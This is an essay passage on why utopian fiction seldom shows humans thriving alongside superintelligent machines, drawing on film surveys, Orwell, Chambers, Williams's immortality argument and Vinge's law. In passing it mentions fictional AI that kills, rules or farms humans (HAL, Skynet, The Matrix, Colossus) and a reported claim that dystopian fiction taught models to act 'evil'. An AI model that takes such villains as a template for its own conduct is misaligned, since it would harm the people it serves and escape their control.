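# Why utopian fiction has struggled to depict humans living well alongside superintelligent machines

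## What the stories are and how rarely they show a good life

Utopian fiction describes imagined societies that are better than the author's own. The genre takes its name from Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, and for most of its history the people in it did the work and the thinking themselves. Over the past century and a half, writers have added machines that think, and then machines that think better than any human. Nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade have an AI character of some kind, according to *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an analysis by the data newsletter Stat Significant. Very few of them show ordinary people living alongside powerful machines in a way a viewer would want to live. It is unclear whether this is a weakness in the storytelling or a sign that something is wrong with the life itself.

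A utopia is an imagined society that its author presents as much better than the author's own. People also use the word as an insult, for an impossible dream or a perfection imposed by force, so it helps to require as well that the inhabitants have good reason to want the life they have. The original example is More's island, where nobody owns property or goes hungry, though the slaves who do its dirtiest work may not have good reason to want their lives.

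A dystopia is an imagined society that its author presents as much worse than the reader's own, even if its rulers call it perfect. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), nearly everyone is healthy, employed and content because the state breeds, conditions and drugs them to be. Protopia is the technology writer Kevin Kelly's term for a future that keeps improving gradually without reaching a final state. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) comes close to depicting one. Over several decades, its officials, scientists and activists bring carbon emissions down, but many people die along the way and many problems remain at the end.

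Post-scarcity is a condition in which goods and services are so abundant that nobody must work to live. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, for example, a device makes the crew's dinner on request. A superintelligent machine is one that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, like the Minds that run the ships and habitats in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, plays excellent chess and reads lips, but it doesn't really qualify because a lone astronaut manages to switch it off.

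Few stories combine superintelligent machines, abundance and people who are living well, though each is common in fiction on its own. *Star Trek* depicts abundance with humans in command, and Huxley's *Brave New World* depicts comfort without thinking machines.

### How the machine got into utopia

More's Utopians work six hours a day, which More says is enough because everybody works and nobody wastes labour on luxuries. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation employs every citizen from 21 to 45 in an "industrial army" and gives each of them an equal share of what it produces. There are gadgets, such as music by telephone, but people run everything. William Morris disliked the book and answered it with *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which a visitor to a future England finds no money, hardly any government, and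 people who make things by hand because they enjoy it and use machines only for work that would be irksome by hand.

All three authors focus their ingenuity on how to share work, organise it or make it pleasant. None has to explain why the inhabitants matter to their society, because the society would stop functioning without them.

In June 1863, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He suggested that machines were a kind of mechanical life, evolving far faster than animals or plants through selection by their human makers, and that they would eventually replace humans as the dominant species. Butler did not expect them to be cruel. He thought humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and might well be better off tame than they had been wild. He still called on his readers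 to destroy every machine immediately.

Butler's letter grew into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds an unknown country and gets into trouble there for carrying a watch. Centuries earlier, the Erewhonians had fought a civil war over machinery, wrecked most of it and banned its return. They did so because of a treatise, which the narrator translates, on what machines would evolve into if people let them. Some reviewers thought these chapters were a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied. *Erewhon* is a satire, and Butler does not recommend the country, but it remains one of the earliest utopian works to include thinking machines, and its society has decided to keep them out. In his letter, Butler also rejects them, despite the promise that they would treat people well.

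### Is AI fiction nearly all dystopian?

Many people believe that little has changed since. Press Herald's *AI poses a lot of problems for the film industry* (2024) says films have a "uniformly negative view" of artificial intelligence. Researchers make the same complaint in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, recalls that when the group began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. Lists of well-known AI films give the same impression. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) lists Skynet's nuclear holocaust, HAL, and *WALL-E*, whose humans live in total comfort on a cruise ship, glued to their screens, and leave all their thinking to computers.

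But famous films are a poor sample. After the AI company Anthropic claimed that dystopian science fiction had taught its models to act "evil", Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and society, looked for a count that linked AI in films to the kinds of future they depict. He found none, so he made one. His count, reported in Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, covers 169 films from 1927 to 2026, from 31 countries and in 21 languages, all with AI at the centre of the plot.

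Maynard gave each film two codes. One records whether the film portrays the AI as a risk, a benefit, neutral background, or something more complex. The other records the state of the future that the film shows. Separate codes make sense because a film can show a kindly robot in a ruined world. Maynard drew up eight categories for the state of the future, partly from earlier scholarship and partly from the films.

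| Future state | What the film shows |
|---|---|
| Dystopia | A world substantially worse than the present, with AI as a cause or instrument. Humans suffer, but the story of the future is still theirs |
| Utopia | A stable, working society that meets human needs, from food and safety up to esteem and self-fulfilment. AI may run it, share in it or stay out of sight |
| Protopia | Gradual improvement, with no claim of arrival |
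| Continuation | The present plus AI. Private life feels different, while the structure of the world stays the same |
| Inheritance | AI succeeds humanity, as a welcome heir |
| Supersession | AI defeats, displaces or wipes out humanity, as a loss |
| Heterogeneous | Several different futures side by side, with no resolution |
| Agonistic | A future that stays contested, where the contest is the film's point |

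Dystopia is the largest group at 32%, continuation is second at 22%, and protopia has 12%. So Maynard is right that most of these films are not dystopian in his sense, and it is false to call them "uniformly negative". He also finds that the dystopian share has been falling since 1927 while protopian films have become more common. American films are less often dystopian than British or Japanese ones.

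Maynard's commentary gives no separate figure for utopian stories, but its other figures limit how large their share can be. Dystopia, continuation and protopia add up to 66%, which leaves 34% for utopia and four other categories. Since continuation ranks second, utopia cannot be above 22%, and it is probably well below that.

The categories also make the headline result sound more positive than it is. A film in which machines exterminate humanity belongs under supersession, so it falls outside the 32%, though most viewers would call it dystopian. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system in a city much like today's, seems to fit under continuation, but it doesn't show a better society. Protopia at 12% means about 20 films in a century, and the definition doesn't require the machines in them to be superintelligent.

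Maynard acknowledges that his categories are subjective and that someone else could sort the films differently, although he did check the results for robustness. For the work he used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant he calls "not-always-reliable", and he says the study is not of publishable standard. Counting titles also gives a small independent film the same weight as a Hollywood blockbuster.

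In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) looked at nine widely seen films, each with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb, and linked the live-action dystopian classics among them to pessimism about technology. Nine films can illustrate a pattern but not prove it. Even so, the popular belief may fairly describe the films people have watched while misrepresenting the full range of films made.

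Other counts conflict with Maynard's on the trend. Stat Significant used a model to judge, from more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries, whether each film had an AI character and whose side it was on. The AI was a villain about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years. In *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, published in The Conversation, Paula Murphy examined more than 50 films and found the fear of AI "remarkably consistent" from the Cold War to the internet age. Part of the disagreement comes from what each of them measured. Films can feature AI villains as often as before and still show fewer ruined futures, because a villain can lose and the world can return to normal. The steady share of villains is harder to reconcile with Maynard's other finding, a slight shift towards films about the benefits of AI. But the samples differ, and none of these counts is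 strong enough to settle the question.

What friendly machines do in these stories matters more here than how many there are. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 AI films by shared vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27% of the text that the software could classify and was full of references to guns, trucks and Terminators. The second largest, "support", made up 22% of that text, and its typical words include "fight", "escape", "battle" and "destroy". It consists mainly of *Star Wars*, where the helpful robots are helping to fight a war. The groups about machines as systems or institutions draw heavily on *The Matrix*, where the machines keep humans as a power source, and on *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, where a government hands its defence to a supercomputer.

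Older, more optimistic science fiction doesn't fill the gap. The Pudding (2024), which publishes data-driven visual essays, analysed the 200 most popular science fiction films and shows of each decade since the 1950s. It describes an older kind of story in which something mysterious threatens people, they investigate it with science, and they win. Such stories are optimistic about human ingenuity in a crisis, but only a few of the 1950s titles were set in the future, so most had no future society to show.

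Film scholars have noticed the absence too. In *Delineating the Missing Film Genre*, Bunn reports seeing only dystopia in science fiction film and, in other genres, the existing social system repeatedly. In *Utopia, Dystopia, Film*, Toderici reviews the case for treating utopian film as a separate genre, whose supposed members include *Metropolis*, *Lost Horizon*, *Alphaville* and *Blade Runner*. Of those four, only *Lost Horizon* centres on a place the audience is meant to long for, a Himalayan valley with no thinking machines.

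Comparable figures for novels and stories are harder to find. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with Japanese critics and writers to sort 115 fictional AI systems into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure. Their categories describe the machines, with little about how the people around them live. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works is more relevant because it compares the hopes in AI stories with the fears.

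### Three explanations

Stories about AI vary a great deal, and friendly machines are common, but few stories show humans living well in a society that superintelligent machines sustain. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the popular one. There are three main possible explanations, and all of them could be partly true. Since any of them would predict dull novels about contented people, the useful evidence is where their predictions differ.

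Good futures may be hard to describe. Plots need trouble, an author has to write dialogue for a mind much cleverer than their own, and a careful account of a well-run society tends to read like a brochure. If this fully explains the problem, utopias without superintelligent machines should be hard to write too. Money should do little to help, but skill should make a difference, so the best writers should find at least partial solutions. Readers should also dislike the book rather than the society it describes, so someone who gave up on the novel might still be happy to live there.

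Perhaps hopeful stories about AI are rare because hardly anyone has had a reason to write them. A killer robot gives a studio a villain and a climax, and studios like to finance what has sold before. The people who fund prizes for hopeful stories seem to hold a similar view. Scientific American reports that the Future of Life Institute has run a competition for imagined worlds with friendly AI and has helped to set up a contest that pays for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. If incentives are the obstacle, convincing stories should start to appear once somebody pays for them, and some should find an audience. The number of hopeful stories should also rise and fall with the market across countries and decades, and the paid-for stories should not consistently lack any one thing.

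The remaining possibility is that the life really does lack something, and that writers and readers can tell. In a society where machines do everything better or more cheaply, human effort is never needed. Abundance does not obviously make up for this redundancy. Javorsky raises the worry herself when she asks what meaning, aspiration and purpose would look like "in a world of shared abundance". If she has found a real problem, even the best-written and best-paid attempts should draw the same complaint about the life they depict. Authors should keep adding something that still needs a human being, such as a war, a frontier or a task that the machines for some reason can't do. The loss should also show up outside fiction, among people whom machines already outperform and people who no longer have to work for a living. If most of them are doing well, that would be strong evidence against this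 explanation.

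## Boredom for the reader and boredom for the inhabitant

People who call a utopia boring may mean that the book is dull or that life in the society would be dull. Critics often conflate the two. When Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future, says that utopias tend to sound "dull, homogeneous and alien", he could be objecting to the writing, the place or both.

A utopia that is dull to read about may not be dull to live in. A week at a lake with old friends might be the best week of someone's year, but a faithful account of the swimming and meals would bore most readers. Conversely, plenty of people enjoy reading about the battle of Stalingrad without wishing they had been there. Readers keep turning pages because they don't know whether something bad will happen to a person they care about, and most people would like less of that uncertainty in their own lives. Showing that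 a society would bore its inhabitants therefore takes a separate argument.

### What a plot needs

A conventional plot needs a character who wants something, an obstacle in the way, and a stake, which is something the character or someone else will lose if the attempt fails. The want gives the character a reason to act, the obstacle keeps them from succeeding immediately, and the stake gives them a reason to keep trying.

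Good societies deliberately remove the obstacles that many plots depend on. *Oliver Twist* depends on the workhouse, *Les Misérables* on a man's imprisonment for stealing bread, and much of Jane Austen on the need for women without money to marry men who have it. Decent welfare, sensible courts and paid work for women would end most of these stories within a few chapters, and nearly everyone would think that a good trade. A *Time* article on why modern science fiction is so gloomy points out that perfect societies leave little room for narrative tension. The novelist Adam Johnson joked that Dante must have wondered why the *Inferno* was the big hit and not the *Paradiso*. Emily St. John Mandel, whose novel *Station Eleven* follows a theatre troupe through a ruined America, told *Time* that a dystopian setting comes with "automatic, built-in drama".

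Still, some trouble remains in any society that people run for themselves. Crops can fail and doctors can be wrong. Even in the gentle England of Morris's *News from Nowhere*, a jealous man attacks his rival with an axe and is killed in the struggle.

A superintelligent machine can remove most of the stakes that remain in a utopia. Suppose a girl goes missing in the hills at dusk. In Morris's England, the neighbours would go out with lanterns, and the search would fill a chapter. In a machine-managed society, where machines run production and often the government, a machine would have located her and sent something to bring her home before her parents noticed she was gone. The author can have her fall off a cliff, but in many of these stories the machines keep a copy of everyone's mind and can bring her back, so even death isn't much of a stake.

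The writer therefore has to explain, each time something goes wrong, why the machine didn't stop it. If the machine didn't know about the problem or couldn't fix it, it begins to look less than superintelligent, and if it knew and chose not to help, readers will start to wonder about its motives.

The conflicts that survive abundance are mostly between people. No machine can make Anna love Ben without altering her, and a society that alters her has become the one in *Brave New World*. Rivalry, grief, embarrassment, estrangement between brothers and the difficulty of deciding what to do with one's life could all remain. These troubles give a novelist plenty of material, and most literary novels use nothing else. But they could happen almost anywhere, so an author who relies on them alone may write a good book about a divorce in which the superintelligence is only part of the background.

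### The usual ways round the problem

Writers of utopias have long known about this problem and have a handful of standard devices for dealing with it. Each works up to a point but has a drawback.

The oldest device for holding the reader's interest is the visitor. More has a traveller come back and describe the island, while Bellamy and Morris send an outsider in and have the locals explain things to him. The visitor wants to understand the place and is held back by his ignorance, but someone nearly always answers his questions straight away, so the tension is brief. In *Looking Backward*, a doctor spends much of the book answering the narrator's questions about wages, shops and courts, and Bellamy adds a romance with the doctor's daughter to keep the story moving. The tour also gives a lopsided picture, because readers learn how the society distributes goods but hardly ever see anyone there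 having an ordinary bad day.

Another device is to set the story where the good society meets something worse. The crews in *Star Trek* leave a comfortable Earth and seldom go back for long, and Iain M. Banks sets most of his Culture stories at that society's edge. This brings back wars, spies and danger, but readers see people defending the good life more often than living it. The device can also give the impression that anyone interesting would want to leave.

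A hidden flaw is probably the best device for giving a utopia a plot. In Lois Lowry's *The Giver* (1993), a boy in an orderly and painless community discovers that what the adults call "release" is killing. There is a truth to find out, people who keep it secret, and a danger to everybody's life. But once the hero finds the flaw, the place is a dystopia, so the device defeats the purpose of writing a utopia. Readers have also learned from such stories to be suspicious. Ursula K. Le Guin uses that suspicion in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). Her narrator describes a joyful city, asks whether the reader believes in it, assumes that the answer is no, and only then adds the tormented child in a basement on whom all the joy depends.

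An author can also tell the story of how the good society was founded. Kim Stanley Robinson does this in *The Ministry for the Future*, and Morris does it in the middle of *News from Nowhere*, where more happens in an old man's account of the revolution than in the rest of the book. Such a story has real obstacles and an outcome that matters. But the struggle is over when the good society begins, so a book about the founding leaves out most of the life its characters fought for.

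Some writers keep more trouble in their imagined futures. Daniel Suarez told Time magazine that his thriller *Change Agent* is set in a near future where black-market gene editing has created serious problems, but doctors have cured countless inherited disorders and farming is becoming sustainable. He expects the real future to be similarly mixed. He may well be right, but a novel set in a mixed world doesn't test whether a writer can make a good world interesting.

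### Orwell's argument from toothache

George Orwell thought the failure went deeper than plot. He published his essay "Can Socialists Be Happy?" under the name John Freeman in December 1943 in *Tribune*, the left-wing weekly where he was literary editor.

Orwell starts with Dickens, whom he considers almost the only modern writer to make happiness convincing. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* seem to enjoy their dinner, and Orwell thinks this is because they have enough to eat for once. Pawnshops and sweated labour are just outside the door. Their happiness convinces readers because Christmas comes only once a year and everyone knows they will go hungry again.

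Orwell then goes through the failures. In the utopias of H. G. Wells, war, dirt, disease and overwork have vanished. Everyone wants that, he says, yet hardly anyone wants to live in the result. Morris's England leaves behind "a sort of watery melancholy". Swift excelled at attacking human beings, but when he tried to describe creatures he admired, he came up with the Houyhnhnms, rational horses who have no quarrels or passions and seem rather glad to die. Depictions of heaven are no better, since most Christian writers either call it indescribable or fall back on gold and hymns. Nor does adding pleasure help. Voltaire describes a king and his mistress who are always happily feasting, hunting and making love, and Orwell asks who would not be sick of it after a few weeks.

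Orwell argues that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot even imagine it, except as a contrast with something worse. Medieval songs about spring are cheerful because spring meant fresh meat and milk after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest, and poor people paved it with gold. Once the bliss becomes permanent, the contrast disappears. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

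Orwell's account explains well why the books are dull, but it is a much weaker argument against living in a utopia, and he moves between the two complaints without saying so. He first criticises the books, calling favourable utopias lacking in vitality, and then asks whether anyone wants to live in Wells's. The man with toothache is wrong if he thinks that losing the pain will keep him happy for ever, and his life without it wouldn't make an interesting chapter, but he should still have the tooth treated. Orwell more or less accepts this, since he doesn't tell socialists to give up. He tells them that their real aim is human brotherhood, that happiness may always be a by-product, and that nobody should try to foresee the details.

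The people in his examples don't suffer, but almost none of them have an unfinished project either. They rest, feast, sing hymns or avoid fuss. Voltaire's lovers may be tedious because they lack a project rather than because they lack pain. Contrast also doesn't require misery. A hungry walk before dinner or a bad rehearsal before a concert can provide it, and a society could abolish poverty and still have both.

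If the strong form of Orwell's claim is right, a story about people who have enough and will continue to have enough should fail with readers.

### A quiet book that readers liked

Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) is about as close to such a story as popular science fiction gets. It takes place on Panga, a moon whose people came close to wrecking their environment and then stopped. Centuries earlier, their factory robots had become conscious, put down their tools and gone to live in the wilderness, and the humans let them go. Sibling Dex, a monk, travels between villages, listens to people's troubles and makes them tea. Dex is good at this but restless, so they set off for a ruined hermitage in the hope of hearing crickets, which have become very rare. On the way, Dex meets Mosscap, a robot that has come to find out what humans need. Nearly the whole plot consists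 of the two of them walking and talking.

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention voted Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* the Hugo Award for Best Novella in a year with 2,235 valid final ballots (The Hugo Awards, *2022 Hugo Awards Announced*, 2022). It also won the novella prize at the first Utopia Awards (Locus, *Inaugural Utopia Awards Winners*, 2022). A couple of thousand committed fans aren't the general public, but they are enough to show that this kind of fiction has an audience.

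In the interview *Sending a hug into the world* (Smart Bitches, Trashy Books), Chambers discusses writing *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* to comfort readers, with the goal of sending out a hug. Best (2023), in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, thinks it met a need for comfort during the COVID-19 pandemic, and says its low stakes gave her "almost a meditative refuge" from the pressure to keep working. She also admits that some readers, including a friend of hers, see its idealism as a weakness.

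Best's reaction suggests that Orwell may be right that happiness in fiction works by contrast, but wrong that the author has to provide the misery, as with the pawnshops alongside the pudding. Tired and frightened readers can bring their own. For someone in the second year of a pandemic, a monk who makes tea for strangers is relief enough. Someone who had grown up on Panga would have less misery to contrast with the story, and might find the book very slow.

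Chambers hasn't removed conflict altogether, either. Amal El-Mohtar's review of the novella for NPR, WNYC's *A Monk And A Robot Meet In A Forest*, connects it to a discussion among writers about how much conflict a story can lose before it stops being engaging. Dex could get hurt on the old road to the hermitage, but most of the conflict is internal. Gautam Bhatia, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, says that inward conflicts are the only ones left on Panga, and that Dex lacks a purpose. The plot therefore still has the usual goal and obstacle, though both are within Dex, who wants their life to feel like enough.

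In *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, the robot Mosscap tells Dex that animals have no purpose and that "it is enough to exist in the world and marvel at it". Dex argues that wanting a purpose is part of being human, and Mosscap wonders whether somebody taught Dex to want one. Bhatia compares Dex's need for purpose to Mosscap's dread of factories. Mosscap never worked in a factory, but it inherited the dread from the older robots whose parts make up its body. Dex's need might similarly be left over from an age when people got their purpose from fighting over things.

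Both reviewers also found the calm forced in places. El-Mohtar was jarred when Dex wakes up and reaches for a pocket computer, hoping to find something that will replace their weariness. This habit from her own anxious decade seemed out of place in such a generous and secure society. Bhatia thinks the near-total absence of coercion comes too easily, and wants to know how people on Panga handle discontent that turns violent. Panga is peaceful partly because Chambers leaves out the situations where trouble would arise.

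The novella has a more serious limitation for stories about superintelligent machines, because its machines have left. Machines don't manage Panga, so the villagers farm, build and mend things themselves, and they need Dex's tea because no robot makes it for them. Chambers has shown that a book can do without villains and disasters when people still have all the work, but not that it can do without the work too. She could have kept almost any trouble, and she chose a comfortable person's feeling that comfort isn't enough. That worry is about the life itself, so better writing wouldn't remove it.

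### Would the inhabitants be bored?

The best-known argument that the inhabitants would be bored is in Bernard Williams's essay on immortality, "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has been taking an elixir of life for some three hundred years and has the body of a woman of about forty. She has become cold and indifferent, and finds that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies.

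Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one a person has on the assumption that they will go on living, such as the desire for food or painkillers. A categorical desire, such as the desire to see their children grow up or to finish a novel, gives them a reason to go on living. Someone who has lost every reason to live may still want painkillers.

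Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, lay the argument out in seven steps. With some of the joins removed, it goes like this:

1. Every categorical desire is exhaustible. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy it or lose interest in it.
2. So anyone who lives long enough will reach a time when the categorical desires they have now no longer move them.
3. By then they will either be intolerably bored or have acquired new and different categorical desires.
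4. If they are bored, they have no reason to go on.
5. If they have new desires, their character has changed so much that the person who wanted to live on has no reason to care about the life that results.
6. So nobody now has a reason to want to live beyond that time.

Williams argued that Elina faced a problem whether or not her character changed. He thought she was bored because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. If her character stays fixed, only a limited number of things can matter to her, and she will eventually run out of them. If it changes, there may be plenty more to do, but the person doing it will be someone else, or someone so different that Elina had no reason to want that future for her.

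Pereira and Timmerman support step 5 with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but would also reverse her tastes, replace her friends and leave her with projects that seem bizarre to her now. They expect most people to hesitate or refuse, but they offer no survey, and many twenty-year-olds might take the treatment.

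Williams wrote about endless life, but the same problem arises whenever people run out of things worth doing before they run out of time. Elina is only a little more than three hundred years old. Machines could make the problem arise sooner. Someone whose ambitions were to see every Vermeer and cross Antarctica might need a lifetime to do both now. If a machine took care of the money, the permits and the risk of frostbite, they might finish by forty. So the argument could apply even to a utopia where people die at ninety, though with less force.

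### Repeatable pleasures and other replies

John Martin Fischer gave the most influential reply in his 1994 article "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". He pointed out that only some pleasures, perhaps including climbing Everest, are self-exhausting, meaning that people want them once or a few times. Others are repeatable, such as good food, sex, music and prayer. People who play their favourite song on a loop will come to hate it, but they can go on liking it indefinitely if they leave enough time between hearings. The philosopher Corliss Lamont had made a similar point about water, which he had been drinking for sixty-two years and still loved.

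Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, doubts that this can go on for ever. He imagines someone who has toured all the great museums of the galaxy and seen billions of wonderful works. He says there will always be another painting they haven't seen, but it won't be new in a way that engages them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, think Kagan is misled by a metaphor. He treats the good things in life like books in a very large but finite library, from which a reader takes the information and moves on. But people keep writing books, and most of what anyone gets from a novel or a friend isn't information. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think it would be absurd for someone to say that they have had many friends by now and have got what there is to get out of them.

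This seems right, but Fischer is careful to limit his claim. He describes a healthy, comfortable life with good meals and music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. He agrees that this life lacks much of what people value, including love, friendship and achievement. He claims only that a person living it would have some reason to prefer it to being dead, and a utopia has to do considerably better than that.

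Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin turn to projects that aim at something outside oneself, mainly curing disease. Even if researchers cured every current illness, new viruses would have appeared in the meantime, so the work would never run out. They also mention understanding the physics of the universe, and writing and appreciating novels. In a society with superintelligent machines, people could still write and read novels and have friends, but the machines would presumably cure the new viruses before humans could. Whether people could care about such work when nobody needs them to do it is a different problem from boredom, because people can be fascinated by work even when they aren't needed for it.

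Thaddeus Metz's reply has the same difficulty. He denies that boredom makes a life meaningless. He argues that even if Mother Teresa had been bored by every minute of her work with the poor, her life would still have meant a great deal because of the people she helped. That is true, but the example depends on there being people who need help, and a utopia aims to leave no one in need.

Fischer returned to his article thirty years later and accepted a refinement from another philosopher, Kieran Setiya. Some activities aim at an end point and can lose their appeal once a person reaches it. Others, like going for a walk or talking with a friend, have no end point, and Fischer agrees with Setiya that some of these can stay compelling indefinitely. This helps explain why utopias full of granted wishes sound tedious, since a wish is over as soon as somebody grants it.

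Other philosophers have challenged the claim about changed character. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope whose threads overlap, though none runs the whole length. A person can likewise take up new projects while old ones are still going. This exposes a gap in Williams's reasoning, because each desire may eventually run out without the person ever being left with none. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman add the example of someone who gradually becomes obsessed with golf.

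David Benatar's objection is harder to answer. If people have no reason to care about a future self with quite different desires, then small children have no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman report that one of them wanted to be a professional footballer as a child and would have found it deeply weird to learn he would become a philosopher. It would be absurd to conclude that the boy had no reason to want to reach adulthood. If he had a reason, it's hard to see why a thirty-year-old would have no reason to want to reach three hundred.

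Given these objections, Williams's claim that everyone would necessarily end up like Elina is probably too strong, but a weaker claim might hold. Rosati observes that some people find nearly everything interesting while others have narrow interests and bore easily, so how a very long life would go depends on who is living it. Gorman's similar conclusion is gloomier. Certain people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. A utopia can't admit only the endlessly curious, so it needs some answer to boredom for everyone else.

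### Three immortal societies

Storytellers have tried several answers. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set about a billion years from now in Diaspar, an enclosed city that machines run and keep from decaying. Its people live for about a thousand years, then go through their memories, delete the ones they don't want, and return to the city's memory banks, which recreate them ages later. The memories they kept come back gradually as they settle into the new life.

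Christopher Belshaw proposed a milder version of this in reply to Williams. His boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen, so ordinary forgetfulness might be enough to keep an immortal interested. Roy Perrett grants that it might but finds the idea "nauseating", because someone who keeps forgetting how far they have got never gets anywhere. Clarke's city supports both views. The citizens of Diaspar are not bored. They have art, conversation and adventure games that feel completely real, and the founders provided a Jester to upset things now and then. But nothing they do leads anywhere, and they are terrified of the world outside. Clarke's hero, Alvin, who has no earlier lives and doesn't share the fear, spends the book getting out. Diaspar's inhabitants are content, but readers can still see good reasons not to want their lives.

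In John Boorman's film *Zardoz* (1974), the immortals remember everything and cannot leave. They live on a sheltered estate under the care of an artificial intelligence called the Tabernacle, which rebuilds anyone who dies. Some have sunk into a permanent stupor. Those who break the rules grow old as a punishment but still cannot die. When armed outsiders break in, many of the immortals beg to be killed.

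Boorman's *Zardoz* seems to illustrate Williams's argument, but it mixes boredom with captivity. Elina Makropulos could end her life just by no longer taking her elixir. *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (New Statesman, 2019) contrasts her situation with that of someone who takes a hypothetical elixir that is irreversible and rules out suicide. The people in *Zardoz* are trapped in this second way. It's hard to say how much of their despair comes from the length of their lives and how much from being unable to end them. An author who wanted to find out would have to give the characters a way to die.

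In the last season of the television comedy *The Good Place*, which ended in 2020, four dead humans finally reach heaven, where anyone can have anything. They are attended by Janet, an artificial being who knows everything and can produce any object on request. The residents are in a daze. One of them, the ancient mathematician Hypatia, can barely remember what she used to know, and explains that endless perfection has turned everybody's brain to mush. The newcomers set up a door through which anyone may leave existence for good when they feel ready, rather than trying to improve the pleasures. The residents cheer up as soon as they hear about it.

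The door deals with Gorman's worry fairly directly. If people are free to stop, they don't have to bet on being able to enjoy eternity and need only decide whether they want more of it. In the final episode most of the main characters do run out of things they want, so the writers don't reject Williams, but they depict an ending that his argument leaves out. Jason plays a perfect round of his favourite video game, feels calm, and knows that he has had enough, without having become intolerably bored or turned into somebody else.

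Of the four humans, only Tahani chooses not to go through the door. She finishes a long list of skills she wanted to learn and thinks about leaving. Then she asks to train as one of the architects who design the afterlife for new arrivals, a job in which other people's futures depend on how well she does it.

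## Writing machines cleverer than the author

The first story Vernor Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. A computer has raised the animal's intelligence to the human level, and according to Olson, in *Singularity*, the chimpanzee mostly wants to use it to read.

The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, who had published the chimpanzee story in his magazine *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Arbital, an online reference work about artificial intelligence, reprints it in its entry *Vinge law*.

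Vinge could write the chimpanzee because he was already as clever as it had become, but he couldn't write a superintelligent human. He concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that writers could also show them once they were senile, an option Campbell had never mentioned.

### The missing moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes both fiction and theory about artificial intelligence, turned Vinge's lesson into a law that an author can't write a realistic character who is much smarter than the author. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all.

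A weaker chess player facing Deep Blue knows that it will try to win and will probably succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* stresses that people can still reason about smarter minds. If they know what such a mind wants, they can be more confident about the outcome than about the steps that lead to it.

A thought experiment in the same entry shows what is missing. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a weaker player estimates how likely it is to make each legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those odds. Before any single turn, the player's predictions for the two machines are the same. But if Deep Blue makes a move the player thought unlikely, they should expect to lose sooner, because the move is presumably stronger than they realized. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

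When a novelist writes a superintelligent character, the character's plans are the novelist's guesses at what a cleverer mind might do, and the novelist simply declares that they worked. The novelist can state that a machine is cleverer than any human and show a cured disease or a finished starship as proof, but can't supply the thinking that produced it.

Arbital lists three of Yudkowsky's ways to cheat a little when writing a character cleverer than the author. The author can plant the ingredients of a solution several chapters before the character seems to find them on the spot. The author can also choose only puzzles the character can solve, or make a clever-looking plan succeed, though many such plans fail in real life. The science fiction writer Larry Niven adds that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds.

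These tricks make a character quicker and luckier than the author, but the character's ideas are still ones the author could have. Vinge calls a human-like mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and Niven's trick can depict only that. Vinge thinks a truly greater mind would be a different thing, and he asks whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

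### A wall across the future

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge argued that people would probably create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and thought the old ways of predicting the future would stop working once it came.

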